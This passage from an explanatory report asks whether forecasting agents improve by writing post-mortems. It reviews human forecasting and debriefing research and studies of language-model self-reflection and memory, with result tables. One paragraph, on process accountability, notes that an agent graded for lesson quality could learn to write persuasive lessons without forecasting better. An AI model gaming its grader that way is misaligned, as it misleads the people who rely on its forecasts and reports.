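Ability mattered more consistently. A combined measure of numeracy, spatial reasoning and resistance to tempting wrong answers predicted accuracy in all four seasons, while grit and open-mindedness mostly did not. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also found that intelligence consistently predicts accuracy, and it describes forecasting skill as a stable trait. Kokotajlo reports that forecasters' accuracy in one year of the Good Judgment Project correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next. In most seasons,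 training helped people of high and low ability about equally.

An AI agent's underlying model is the counterpart of a human forecaster's ability. If an agent writes post-mortems for six months and switches to a newer model halfway through, it will probably improve even if the post-mortems don't help, so a fair test has to keep the model the same.

### Should a review judge the outcome or the process?

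Because outcomes can mislead reviewers, as the previous section described, it might be better to grade only the quality of the reasoning. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, during the tournament's final season. They randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or an equal mix of both, over 137 questions and ten months. All the forecasters had the CHAMPS KNOW training and learned how the questions turned out.

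Forecasters in the outcome group received a Brier score whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month. Those in the process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of that score was based on behaviour that had predicted accuracy in earlier seasons, such as the number of forecasts per question and links per written explanation. For the other half, forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful each explanation was and how well it applied the training.

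The outcome group did best. Its averaged forecasts scored 0.28 on the scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the process group. Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones. This widening gap is some of the best evidence that people learn from outcomes. Both groups faced the same questions, so easier questions late in the season cannot explain it.

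This result does not contradict the research on outcome bias, which concerned judgements of single decisions. A Brier score over dozens of questions directly measures the accuracy that forecasters were trying to improve. The process scores were based on practices their designers thought would help, such as adding links to an explanation, which a forecaster can do without thinking any harder. The process group also got its scores less often. The researchers accept that better guidelines might have changed the result.

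The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after viewing one, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's explanations. But when readers updated, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. Explaining a forecast convincingly and forecasting accurately are partly separate skills, so if a second model grades an agent's lessons for quality, the agent could easily learn to write well without forecasting better.

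A group with no accountability in the experiment scored 0.41, far worse than the rest, but it is hard to compare with them because its members had no training and the researchers had not assigned them at random from the same pool. Among forecasters held accountable for outcomes, the averaged forecasts of the trained and untrained groups scored almost the same, at 0.28 and 0.27. Training may mostly reduce the scatter of individual forecasts, which averaging removes anyway. If so, an organisation that already averages many forecasts would gain less from training the forecasters.

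### Does debiasing training last, and does it transfer?

The tournament trained and tested people on the same kind of task. A harder test is whether people use what they learned in a new setting without a reminder. Reviewing earlier research, Chang and colleagues conclude that simply telling people about biases is the cheapest and least effective form of training. Teaching a procedure that counters a bias, such as considering the opposite conclusion, works better.

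In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues compared a computer game with an instructional video as ways to reduce bias. Their second experiment covered three biases: anchoring (staying too close to a number one has just seen), projection (assuming that others think as one does) and representativeness (judging likelihood by resemblance). According to Medical Xpress' *Video games can improve decision-making* (2016), the game reduced these biases by about 32% immediately and 24% at a follow-up at least two months later, while the video reduced them by 25% and 19%.

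Most of the benefit came from instruction, which both groups received. The game also gave players practice and personal feedback on their errors. Its advantage was 7 points at first and 5 points later. This advantage is a rough upper limit on what the feedback contributed, since the game may also have held people's attention better.

Sellier and colleagues (2019) used one of these games to train business school students against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The students also solved a business case in one of their courses, without knowing that it was connected to the training. Because of their timetables, some solved the case before the training and some after.

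In the case, a motor-racing team must decide whether to enter a race. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* explains that the story and the payoffs push readers towards racing, but an objective look at the data should show that the engine is almost certain to fail. Trained students were 29% less likely to choose to race. This is impressive for a single session, and it answers the objection that people use such training only when they know they are being tested for bias. But the order of training depended on the timetable, not the researchers, and PsyPost cautions that the result comes from a single field experiment.

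Other attempts at transfer have gone less well. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students to stop and check themselves for particular biases during diagnosis. The students made no fewer diagnostic errors than untrained ones. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021), Korteling and colleagues found only a dozen studies with proper follow-up. Nearly all tested whether the effect lasted on similar problems, and they concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training improves real-life decisions.

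### Calibration training

Calibration is easier to train than judgement in general. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer general-knowledge questions and state their confidence in each answer. After each session of 200 questions, participants received a detailed report comparing their confidence with their accuracy. They became much better calibrated after the first report, and ten further sessions added little.

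This pattern suggests that people learned a simple correction, such as "my 90% should be 75%", which a recalibration formula can also make. The gains carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. If people had come to understand their own ignorance more deeply, they should have improved more on those tasks.

The type of feedback also matters. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, found that telling forecasters how each event turned out barely improved their performance, while also giving them a summary of their calibration did improve it. A diligent forecaster could have worked out the same summary from the individual outcomes, but few people keep count. An agent's software can easily calculate this summary, which a post-mortem on a single question does not provide.

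Detecting miscalibration takes many forecasts, as the previous section showed. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants could answer 200 questions in one session because the correct answers to general-knowledge questions are already known. Forecasters of world events may need a year or more to collect as many resolved forecasts.

### Feedback can make performance worse

Feedback does not always help. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects from 23,663 observations, across many kinds of task. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the effects were negative. Neither chance variation between studies nor the difference between praise and criticism can account for this. CEBMa, a centre for evidence-based management, also stresses how much the effects vary with the circumstances.

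Kluger and DeNisi later called feedback a "double-edged sword" in *Feedback Interventions*. They explain the variation in its effects by where it directs a person's attention. Feedback tends to help when it keeps attention on the task and how to do it. It helps less, or does harm, when it makes people think about themselves, such as whether they are any good or how they compare with others. In a passage from the original paper that Anthony (2019) quotes, they expect large gains when the task is familiar and the feedback contains cues that support learning and doesn't draw attention to the self.

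The distinction between feedback about the self and feedback about the task is useful for judging an agent's lessons, even though we shouldn't assume that criticism distracts a language model by hurting its pride. Feedback about the self is usually also vague. An agent told "You are overconfident" can only lower its estimates, perhaps on questions where they were already too low. A lesson such as "Check the registration deadline before estimating" changes a particular step, and a developer can see from the log whether the agent took it.

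### After-action reviews

The closest human equivalent of a written post-mortem is the after-action review, or debrief. The US Army developed it, and hospitals and airlines later adopted it. After an exercise or a real event, participants discuss what they expected, what happened, what went well or badly and why, and what to change. In the research, the average session lasted about 18 minutes.

The average effects of debriefs are large. In 2013 researchers combined 46 samples, totaling 2,136 people or teams, and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually strong results. Keiser and Arthur later put the average at 0.79.

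The 2013 result is an effect of 0.67 standard deviations, which puts the average debriefed person or team ahead of about 75% of those who had no debrief. People often summarise this as a 25% improvement in performance because it is 25 percentile points above the middle. The reduction in errors depends on the task and need not be 25%.

These effects are limited evidence about forecasting. Forty of the 46 samples involved simulations, such as a medical team treating a mannequin. A team that gives a drug too late in a simulation can see the delay on video and practise the same procedure again. A forecaster whose 80% prediction fails may have made no mistake, and will never face the same question again. Many of the studies also lacked random assignment. Effects were smaller with objective measures (0.58) than with subjective ratings (1.07), and raters who know that a team has had a debrief may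 score it generously.

Who leads the review may matter. Debriefs with a facilitator had an average effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without one, but only two samples clearly lacked a facilitator. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), which summarizes Keiser and Arthur's findings for child-welfare agencies, reports that reviews of an individual's own performance work better when a subject expert leads them, while team reviews work better when the team leads itself. Reviews also generally work better when participants can consult an objective record, such as a video or documents, although this matters less for an individual with an expert. How closely the review follows a set structure makes little difference.

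*Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training* reports a small randomised trial with teams. On a teamwork scale from 0 to 10, groups with a facilitator improved by 1.2 points and groups without one by 1.4, a difference that was not significant. This fits the pattern for teams, but the trial had no group that skipped the debrief, so practice alone may explain the improvement. *Exploring in-person self-led debriefings for groups of learners in simulation-based education* (Kumar and Somerville, 2024) notes that it is still unclear how debriefs without a facilitator affect results.

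An agent that reviews its own forecasts is like an individual who reviews their own work without an expert, which was the less favourable arrangement in Keiser and Arthur's results. A more capable model or a human specialist could lead the review instead. The agent does have a good record to work from, because its software can store every search and draft.

Reviewing successes seems to help too. *After-event reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) compared soldiers who reviewed only their failures in navigation exercises with soldiers who also reviewed their successes, and the second group improved more. The previous section gave a statistical reason to review both in forecasting. The soldiers' result suggests a benefit even where chance matters less, perhaps because a success can also contain mistakes.

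### Decision journals and pre-mortems

A decision journal is a private, dated record of what someone decided, what they expected and why. Many investors and writers on decision-making recommend keeping one. This is sensible because a written record guards against the memory errors that come with hindsight, but there is almost no direct evidence that journals make people more accurate. The debrief research doesn't provide any, since the 2013 analysis excluded personal diaries on the grounds that a proper debrief needs a second source of information.

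The closest thing to a trial of decision journals is the control group of the Good Judgment Project. Its members in effect kept a scored decision journal, but veterans did no better than newcomers. They were not required to review their old entries, so a journal with regular reviews might help more. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that writing forecasts down and seeing the scores is enough to make people better forecasters.

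Pre-mortems have somewhat more support, most of it indirect. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan or forecast has failed, before the outcome is known, and ask why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. *Back to the future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found that people give more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain to have happened. It did not test whether the reasons were correct, although advocates of pre-mortems often cite it as showing that the method makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the causes of future outcomes.

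In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other kinds of critique did. This helps if people start out overconfident, as they often do about plans, but it would make a well-calibrated forecaster underconfident.

There is better evidence for a simpler exercise, listing reasons why one's answer might be wrong. In *Reasons for confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people write down reasons for and against their answers to general-knowledge questions. Writing a reason against the chosen answer improved calibration, but writing a reason for it did not, presumably because people think of supporting reasons without prompting. The scenario course in the Good Judgment Project's first season also resembled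 a pre-mortem, since it taught forecasters to consider worst cases and challenge assumptions. Its graduates beat the control group by 11%, but the course also taught several other things, which may explain the difference.

Pre-mortems avoid hindsight bias because nobody knows the outcome yet, and they can improve the current forecast, while post-mortems can only improve later ones. However, pre-mortems cannot reveal errors that the forecaster cannot imagine.

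### When do people learn from error?

The accountability experiment was an unusually good setting for learning. Chang and colleagues note that forecasters had more than 130 questions over ten months, each with a clear answer, and received regular feedback while new questions kept opening. They leave open whether people would learn as much with fewer chances. Together with the research on training and debriefs, this suggests several conditions that an experiment on agents could test.

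| People learn more when | What to check in an agent |
|---|---|
| They get clear answers to many similar questions | How many questions of the same type resolved before the agent wrote its lesson? |
| Feedback summarises many results | Does the reviewer see a calibration record, or only the latest miss? |
| Feedback concerns a step in the task | Does the lesson name an action, and does the log show that the agent took it? |
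| Someone with more knowledge leads an individual's review | Does the reviewer know anything that the forecasting agent did not? |
| They review successes as well as failures | Does a forecast that did well also get a review? |
| The new task resembles the old one | Does the agent improve on question types that produced none of its lessons? |

Each check requires comparing the same model with and without the lessons on the same questions, because people and agents can both improve for other reasons. Two of the conditions, clear answers and summaries of many results, have stronger support because the experiments behind them involved forecasting or similar tasks. The evidence for an expert reviewer's advantage comes almost entirely from other tasks.

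Agents may have an advantage over people in applying what they learn. Much of people's difficulty in transferring training to new problems comes from not thinking of it when they need it. Software can show an agent a lesson every time it meets a relevant question, which a course can't do for a business student. This advantage depends on the software retrieving the right lesson.

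## Can an agent improve by reflecting on its own failures?

After failing a task, an agent often succeeds if it writes down what went wrong and tries the same task again, provided it gets external feedback that it failed. When it has only its own judgment to rely on, reflection helps much less and can turn right answers into wrong ones. Newer models gain from rechecking answers that are easy to verify, but nobody can verify a forecast until its question resolves.

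### How Reflexion works

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced a method that many later systems build on. It has three parts. An actor, which is a language model, attempts the task. An evaluator scores the attempt, and can be another model, a set of software tests or a simple hand-written rule. A self-reflection model then explains the failure in words. They work together in a loop:

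1. The actor attempts the task, with any earlier reflections on it in the prompt.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt. If it passes, the loop ends.
3. If it fails, the self-reflection model reads the record of the attempt, the score and the earlier reflections, and writes a short diagnosis with advice for next time.
4. The software adds this text to a memory that usually holds one to three reflections, and drops the oldest if the memory is full.
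5. The software resets the task, and the actor tries again.

The model's weights never change. The memory was small because models in 2023 could read only a limited amount of text at once.

One published example comes from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first trial, it searches the drawers, then finds both a mug and a lamp on desk 1. It takes the mug but goes to desk 2 to look for a lamp, which has none. It tries twice to switch on the lamp, nothing happens, and the trial fails.

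In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to start there. On the second trial it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

The diagnosis is doubtful, since the agent also took the mug first on the successful trial. It had failed earlier because it walked away from a lamp in front of it. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, and only because the second trial took place in the same room.

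### What Reflexion achieved

Shinn and colleagues used GPT-3 for ALFWorld and GPT-4 for the other results below, so the scores themselves are now of historical interest.

| Test | Task | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text game | about 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, with search | Questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles | 39% | 51% |
| HotpotQA, relevant passages supplied | The same questions without the search | 68% | 80% |
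| HumanEval, Python | Short programs | 80% | 91% |
| HumanEval, Rust | The 50 hardest problems, in another language | 60% | 68% |
| MBPP, Python | Short programs | 80% | 77% |
| MBPP, Rust | The same kind of problem in Rust | 71% | 75% |
| LeetCode Hard | 40 difficult programming problems | 7.5% | 15% |

In ALFWorld, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials, while an agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Reflexion didn't significantly improve performance. The researchers stopped after four trials and noted that the agent's reflections weren't helpful. A much weaker model, starchat-beta, solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without Reflexion.

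The loss on MBPP in Python shows how much the method depends on its evaluator. For the programming tasks, the agent wrote its own unit tests (small checks that a program gives the right output) and submitted its program once these passed. Programs that passed were wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval but 16.3% of the time on MBPP, so on MBPP the agent often stopped with a faulty program and no reason to reflect.

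The researchers also tested the method with parts removed, using the 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflection but no unit tests, it solved 52%, because it could not tell which programs were already correct and damaged some of them. With unit tests but no written reflection, it also solved 60%. Only the two together raised the score, to 68%. The drop to 52% and the rise to 68% each amount to four problems, so the experiment is suggestive at best. On HotpotQA, a written reflection added 8 points beyond what the agent gained from seeing its previous attempt.

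### Why a forecaster cannot retry

On ALFWorld and HotpotQA, a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, and the software retries only failed tasks, so the score cannot fall. Retrying alone does not explain Reflexion's gain on HotpotQA, since agents that retried without reflecting solved none of the questions they had first got wrong. But between attempts, the software checked the Reflexion agent's answer against the correct one and reported whether they matched, which can reveal a great deal.

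In one example, the agent is asked whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. It answers Doherty and is told that this is wrong. On its next attempt, it counts seven bands for each musician, yet concludes that Craig has been in more, and is marked correct. The question had only two possible answers, so the feedback on the first attempt had already revealed the correct one.

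A yes/no forecasting question also has two possible answers. Once an agent learns that a company did not file for a listing, it can "correct" its forecast perfectly, but the corrected forecast is useless. A post-mortem has to improve forecasts on other questions, where a fact like the lamp's location will seldom help. Reflexion's results are therefore weak evidence for post-mortems, though a later section describes how researchers have adapted the method to forecasting.

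### Three sources of feedback

Research on reflection often groups together experiments in which the agent receives very different information about its attempt.

| Source of feedback | Example | What it adds | Nearest equivalent in forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own opinion | The model rereads its answer and looks for mistakes | More thinking, but no new information | Rereading a forecast before the question resolves |
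| A pass/fail signal | A grader marks the answer wrong | The attempt failed, but not why | The outcome, although a good forecast can also miss |
| Detailed feedback | A failing test shows the expected and actual outputs | Where the attempt went wrong | A check of the agent's record that finds a confusion over units |

In the critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider Reflexion's HotpotQA test unrealistic because it relies on the correct answer, and nobody who already has that answer needs the agent. They accept Reflexion's game and coding tests as fair because a real agent can also observe its surroundings or run its program.

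An outcome is a noisier signal than a grader's verdict, so a reviewer of forecasts has more reason to look for detailed feedback in the agent's record.

### Correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much models improve from their own review alone. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then used the review to answer again. In one version, the software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the process once an answer was correct. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

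| Model and test | First answer | Review guided by the answer key | Two rounds of review without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the answer key, which had kept the models from revising correct answers, revision lowered accuracy in every case where it had previously raised it. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When a revision did change whether an answer was correct, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

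The prompt's wording accounts for some of the damage. Asking a model to find problems may suggest that there are some. Llama 2, an older open model, fell from 62% to 43.5% on GSM8K after one round of being asked to report "any serious problems", but only to 58% when asked to verify its answer and explain. But none of the wordings the researchers tried produced a gain.

Huang and colleagues also found that some published gains came from a poor first prompt. In one test of an earlier method, Self-Refine, the model had to write text that included a list of given words. The Self-Refine paper reported an improvement from 44% to 67% after self-correction. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement more clearly in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. If an agent's reflections keep repeating the same instruction, a developer could try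 putting it in the original prompt.

Kamoi and colleagues similarly found no convincing case, in the literature up to May 2024, of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Models could usually improve an answer once they had reliable feedback, so the difficulty was in producing the feedback. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) makes the same point in its full title, which adds that models "can correct them given the error location".

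In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues make exceptions for tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A model listing politicians born in New York can check each name separately, and a model solving a puzzle that requires a sum equal to 24 can do the arithmetic. They also found that self-correction works when models have been trained extensively for it, often on more than 100,000 examples.

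### What newer models have changed

Since late 2024, the leading AI companies have trained "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer and often check it unprompted. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined whether such models catch their own mistakes, using eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems. They found the first complete answer in each piece of working and looked at what the model wrote afterwards.

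More than 90% of these later reflections confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up between 17% and 48% of the model's output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Its checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by changing their format.

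These figures miss any mistake that a model catches before it reaches an answer, so they probably understate how well reasoning models correct themselves. Kang and colleagues did find that training two smaller models on reasoning with more reflections raised accuracy by about 4 points, almost entirely because the models' first answers were more often correct.

Adding a separate round of correction has had mixed results. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of methods and averaged the results over several models. Reflexion without outside tools lowered accuracy on five of six tests, by 10 to 19 points. With tools such as web search, it raised accuracy on all six, by 2 to 8 points. Models that already reasoned well gained little from any added method.

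However, two methods that used no outside tools did well. Self-Refine raised the average on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 19% to 41%. This appears to contradict Huang and colleagues, but the starting score looks suspiciously low, since GPQA questions normally have four options and guessing should score about 25%. If the test kept that format, the original prompt was probably at fault, and some of the gain came from fixing it.

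Tie and colleagues also measured how often correction helped and how often it did harm, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a method that has the model ask itself checking questions. It repaired 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. If a share *a* of the first answers is right, the change in accuracy is

0.408 × (1 − a) − 0.075 × a

which is positive only if *a* is below about 84%. A model that was right 95% of the time would lose about 5 points at the same rates. Even a fairly careful reviewer can therefore make a strong model worse, simply because there are so many right answers to spoil.

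The most recent direct test is more favourable. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. The gains were largest on logic puzzles that require satisfying a set of conditions at once, which are hard to solve but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94%, Mistral Large from 35% to 65%, and the strongest model, a version of Gemini Pro, from 97% to 100%. Revision made a right answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases.

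On harder tests of knowledge and reasoning, it spoiled as many as 13%, and the gains were smaller. Gemini Pro's score rose only from 34.2% to 35.4% on expert-level questions. On one test, scores tended to improve most for the kinds of problem that were easiest to verify (a correlation of 0.65). In a word game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and did worse as a result.

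Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the same computing power, so an independent second attempt might have helped as much. In earlier work by Huang and colleagues, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers to mathematics problems scored 83%, while a majority vote over the same number of responses scored 88%.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own mistakes than stronger models do, because stronger models make deeper errors.

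Whether a model fixes an error also depends on whose work it thinks it is reviewing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed models the same errors either as part of their own output or as someone else's. They often failed to fix errors in their own output that they could fix in someone else's, a "blind spot" that averaged 64.5%. Making the models continue with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89%, so they evidently had the ability but did not use it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that all 14 models in that study were open-source and had no reasoning training, so the blind-spot figure may not apply to current agents. It suggests reviewing work in a fresh session, where the model sees it as outside material. A developer could easily do the same with a post-mortem.

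An agent may misdiagnose a failure even when it is told clearly that it failed. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent trick questions for a psychological test without copying existing ones. The software marked which questions had failed, and the models explained why before trying again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but the models retried only their failures, as in Reflexion, so the share could not fall.

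In 81% of cases, the models repeated the same kind of failure, such as copying a known question. Among the later failures, the repeat rate was 89% when models just tried again and 84 to 85% when they used one of three kinds of written reflection, so reflecting barely changed which mistakes they made. Some repetition would occur by chance because a few kinds of failure were common. The grading was also done by other language models, which agreed only moderately with human graders. Still, inventing a valid question under several loose constraints is closer to forecasting than solving a logic puzzle is. Models marketed for reasoning had no advantage.

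### Turning reflections into rules for new tasks

A Reflexion agent writes notes about one task and does not use them on others. A post-mortem needs to produce lessons that transfer to other tasks, and several later systems attempt this.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, describe an agent that learns general rules from a set of practice tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails. A language model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, and looks for good habits shared by successes on different tasks. It uses these comparisons to build a list of rules, and can add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. Each new rule starts with a score of two, and the software deletes it if the score falls to zero, so a rule that later experience contradicts should disappear.

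In the exam, the agent gets one attempt at each new task. Its prompt contains the full list of rules and the most similar successes from practice. Zhao and colleagues report that ExpeL beat strong alternatives in three domains. ExpeL is a fairer model of forecasting than Reflexion because its lessons have to work on tasks the agent hasn't seen. But practice still depends on retries, which let the agent compare a failure with a success at the same task. That comparison helps to isolate the mistake, and a forecaster can't make it because each question has only one outcome.

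In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the agent attempts each task in a stream once, with no separate practice period, and never learns the official result. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, then extracts several lessons from it, which are strategies if it judged the attempt a success and warnings if it judged it a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. When a new task arrives, the software searches for lessons from similar tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions.

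On WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. The agents also needed fewer steps. An earlier memory system that stored only successful routines raised Gemini 2.5 Flash to 44.1%. This suggests that recording failures also helps, although the two systems differ in other ways.

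This is good evidence that written lessons can transfer without an answer key. But the conditions were favourable because the tasks reused the same few websites, so a lesson about where a shop keeps its order history would be useful many times. On tasks that involved several sites at once, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose only from 10.3% to 13.8%, or one extra task out of 29. A judge can also tell from an agent's actions whether it probably completed a purchase, but cannot tell from a forecaster's reasoning whether an event will happen.

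Agentic Context Engineering, also from 2025, focuses on how the memory grows. One part of the system attempts tasks, another draws lessons from the attempts, and a "curator" adds those lessons to a playbook that the agent reads. The curator makes small additions and edits and leaves the rest of the playbook alone, because a model that repeatedly rewrites its whole memory tends to shorten it and lose useful detail.

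### Training on reflections

All these systems work through the agent's prompt. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, use reflections to train the model itself. Reinforcement learning normally makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Their method (ERL) adds a reflection and a second attempt:

1. The model attempts a task and receives feedback and a reward.
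2. If the reward is low, it writes a reflection, with access to a memory of earlier reflections that worked.
3. It attempts the same task again with the new reflection in its prompt.
4. Training rewards both attempts for their own results, and rewards the reflection for the result of the second attempt. A reflection that leads to success also enters the memory.
5. The model learns to produce the successful second attempt from the original task alone, without seeing the reflection.

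After training, the model therefore needs neither reflections nor memory. The fourth step also rewards a diagnosis for being useful, however convincing it sounds.

Shi and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Olmo-3-7B, on HotpotQA and two grid games. In FrozenLake the player crosses ice without falling into holes, and in Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models had to work out the rules of both games themselves. The researchers compared their method with standard reinforcement learning, giving both the same number of attempts per task. The table shows the average final reward, where 1 is perfect, for both methods and for versions of the researchers' method with one part removed.

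| Model and task | Standard training | ERL | ERL without memory | ERL without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The full method beat standard training in all six cases. The advertised 81% gain comes from Sokoban, where Qwen went from almost never solving the puzzle to usually solving it, a rise of 0.81 in its success rate. Gains were much smaller on HotpotQA, which is the most like a forecaster's research of the three tasks.

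Removing reflection lowered the final reward in every case. The model still made a second attempt, and it could see its first attempt and a general instruction to do better. Without reflection, Qwen still reached a reward of 0.59 in Sokoban, so about two-thirds of the improvement there came from the second attempt and the training on it. But in FrozenLake, Qwen did worse without reflection than with standard training.

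Removing the memory mattered less. Shi and colleagues report that it slowed learning, but they show this only for Qwen in FrozenLake, where the final reward also fell. In the other five cases, the final reward changed by no more than 0.04, and Olmo did slightly better in Sokoban without the memory. The researchers suggest that when a model is poor at diagnosing its failures, inaccurate early reflections can stay in the memory and mislead later attempts.

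## When do stored lessons make an agent worse?

A stored lesson makes an agent worse when the agent follows it and the lesson is false or doesn't suit the task. False lessons are common because an agent often learns only that an attempt failed, so the model writing the lesson has to guess why. Good lessons can help far more often than they hurt, especially if the agent can check them against the attempts they came from.

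### Tasks gained and tasks lost

An average score can hide the harm done by stored lessons. If they let an agent solve ten tasks it used to fail, but make it fail ten it used to solve, the average stays the same. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) therefore counted newly solved and newly failed tasks separately in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*.

Their agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and first attempted 38 to 54 training tasks in each of five benchmarks without any memory. Each memory system then wrote lessons from the records of those attempts, with success or failure as the only feedback. The lessons stayed fixed while the agent attempted new tasks in three separate trials. Of the five benchmarks, ALFWorld is the household game described in the previous section, ScienceWorld simulates science experiments, and PlanCraft involves crafting items in Minecraft. AppWorld has the agent use apps to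 do everyday tasks, and the retail part of τ³-bench has it serve a shop's customers.

Lee and colleagues tested three established systems: ExpeL, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which stores routines only from successful attempts. Their own system, WikiTrace, writes up to three lessons per attempt and links each one to the full record of the attempt and to a summary of why it succeeded or failed. The prompt includes an instruction to check these sources when a lesson is vague, comes from a failed attempt or contradicts another lesson. A second version had the same lessons but neither the sources nor the instruction.

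| Suite | No memory | ExpeL | ReasoningBank | AWM | WikiTrace, lessons alone | WikiTrace, with sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 94.4 | 94.4 | 92.1 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 94.3 | 98.0 | 92.8 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 83.7 | 91.9 | 85.0 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| PlanCraft, familiar items | 72.3 | 74.0 | 84.7 | 76.3 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
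| PlanCraft, new items | 56.3 | 51.0 | 61.3 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| τ³-bench, retail | 86.8 | 82.5 | 86.4 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| AppWorld, familiar apps | 75.4 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| AppWorld, new apps | 72.7 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 73.4 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Average | 79.5 | 80.3 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 87.0 | 90.2 |

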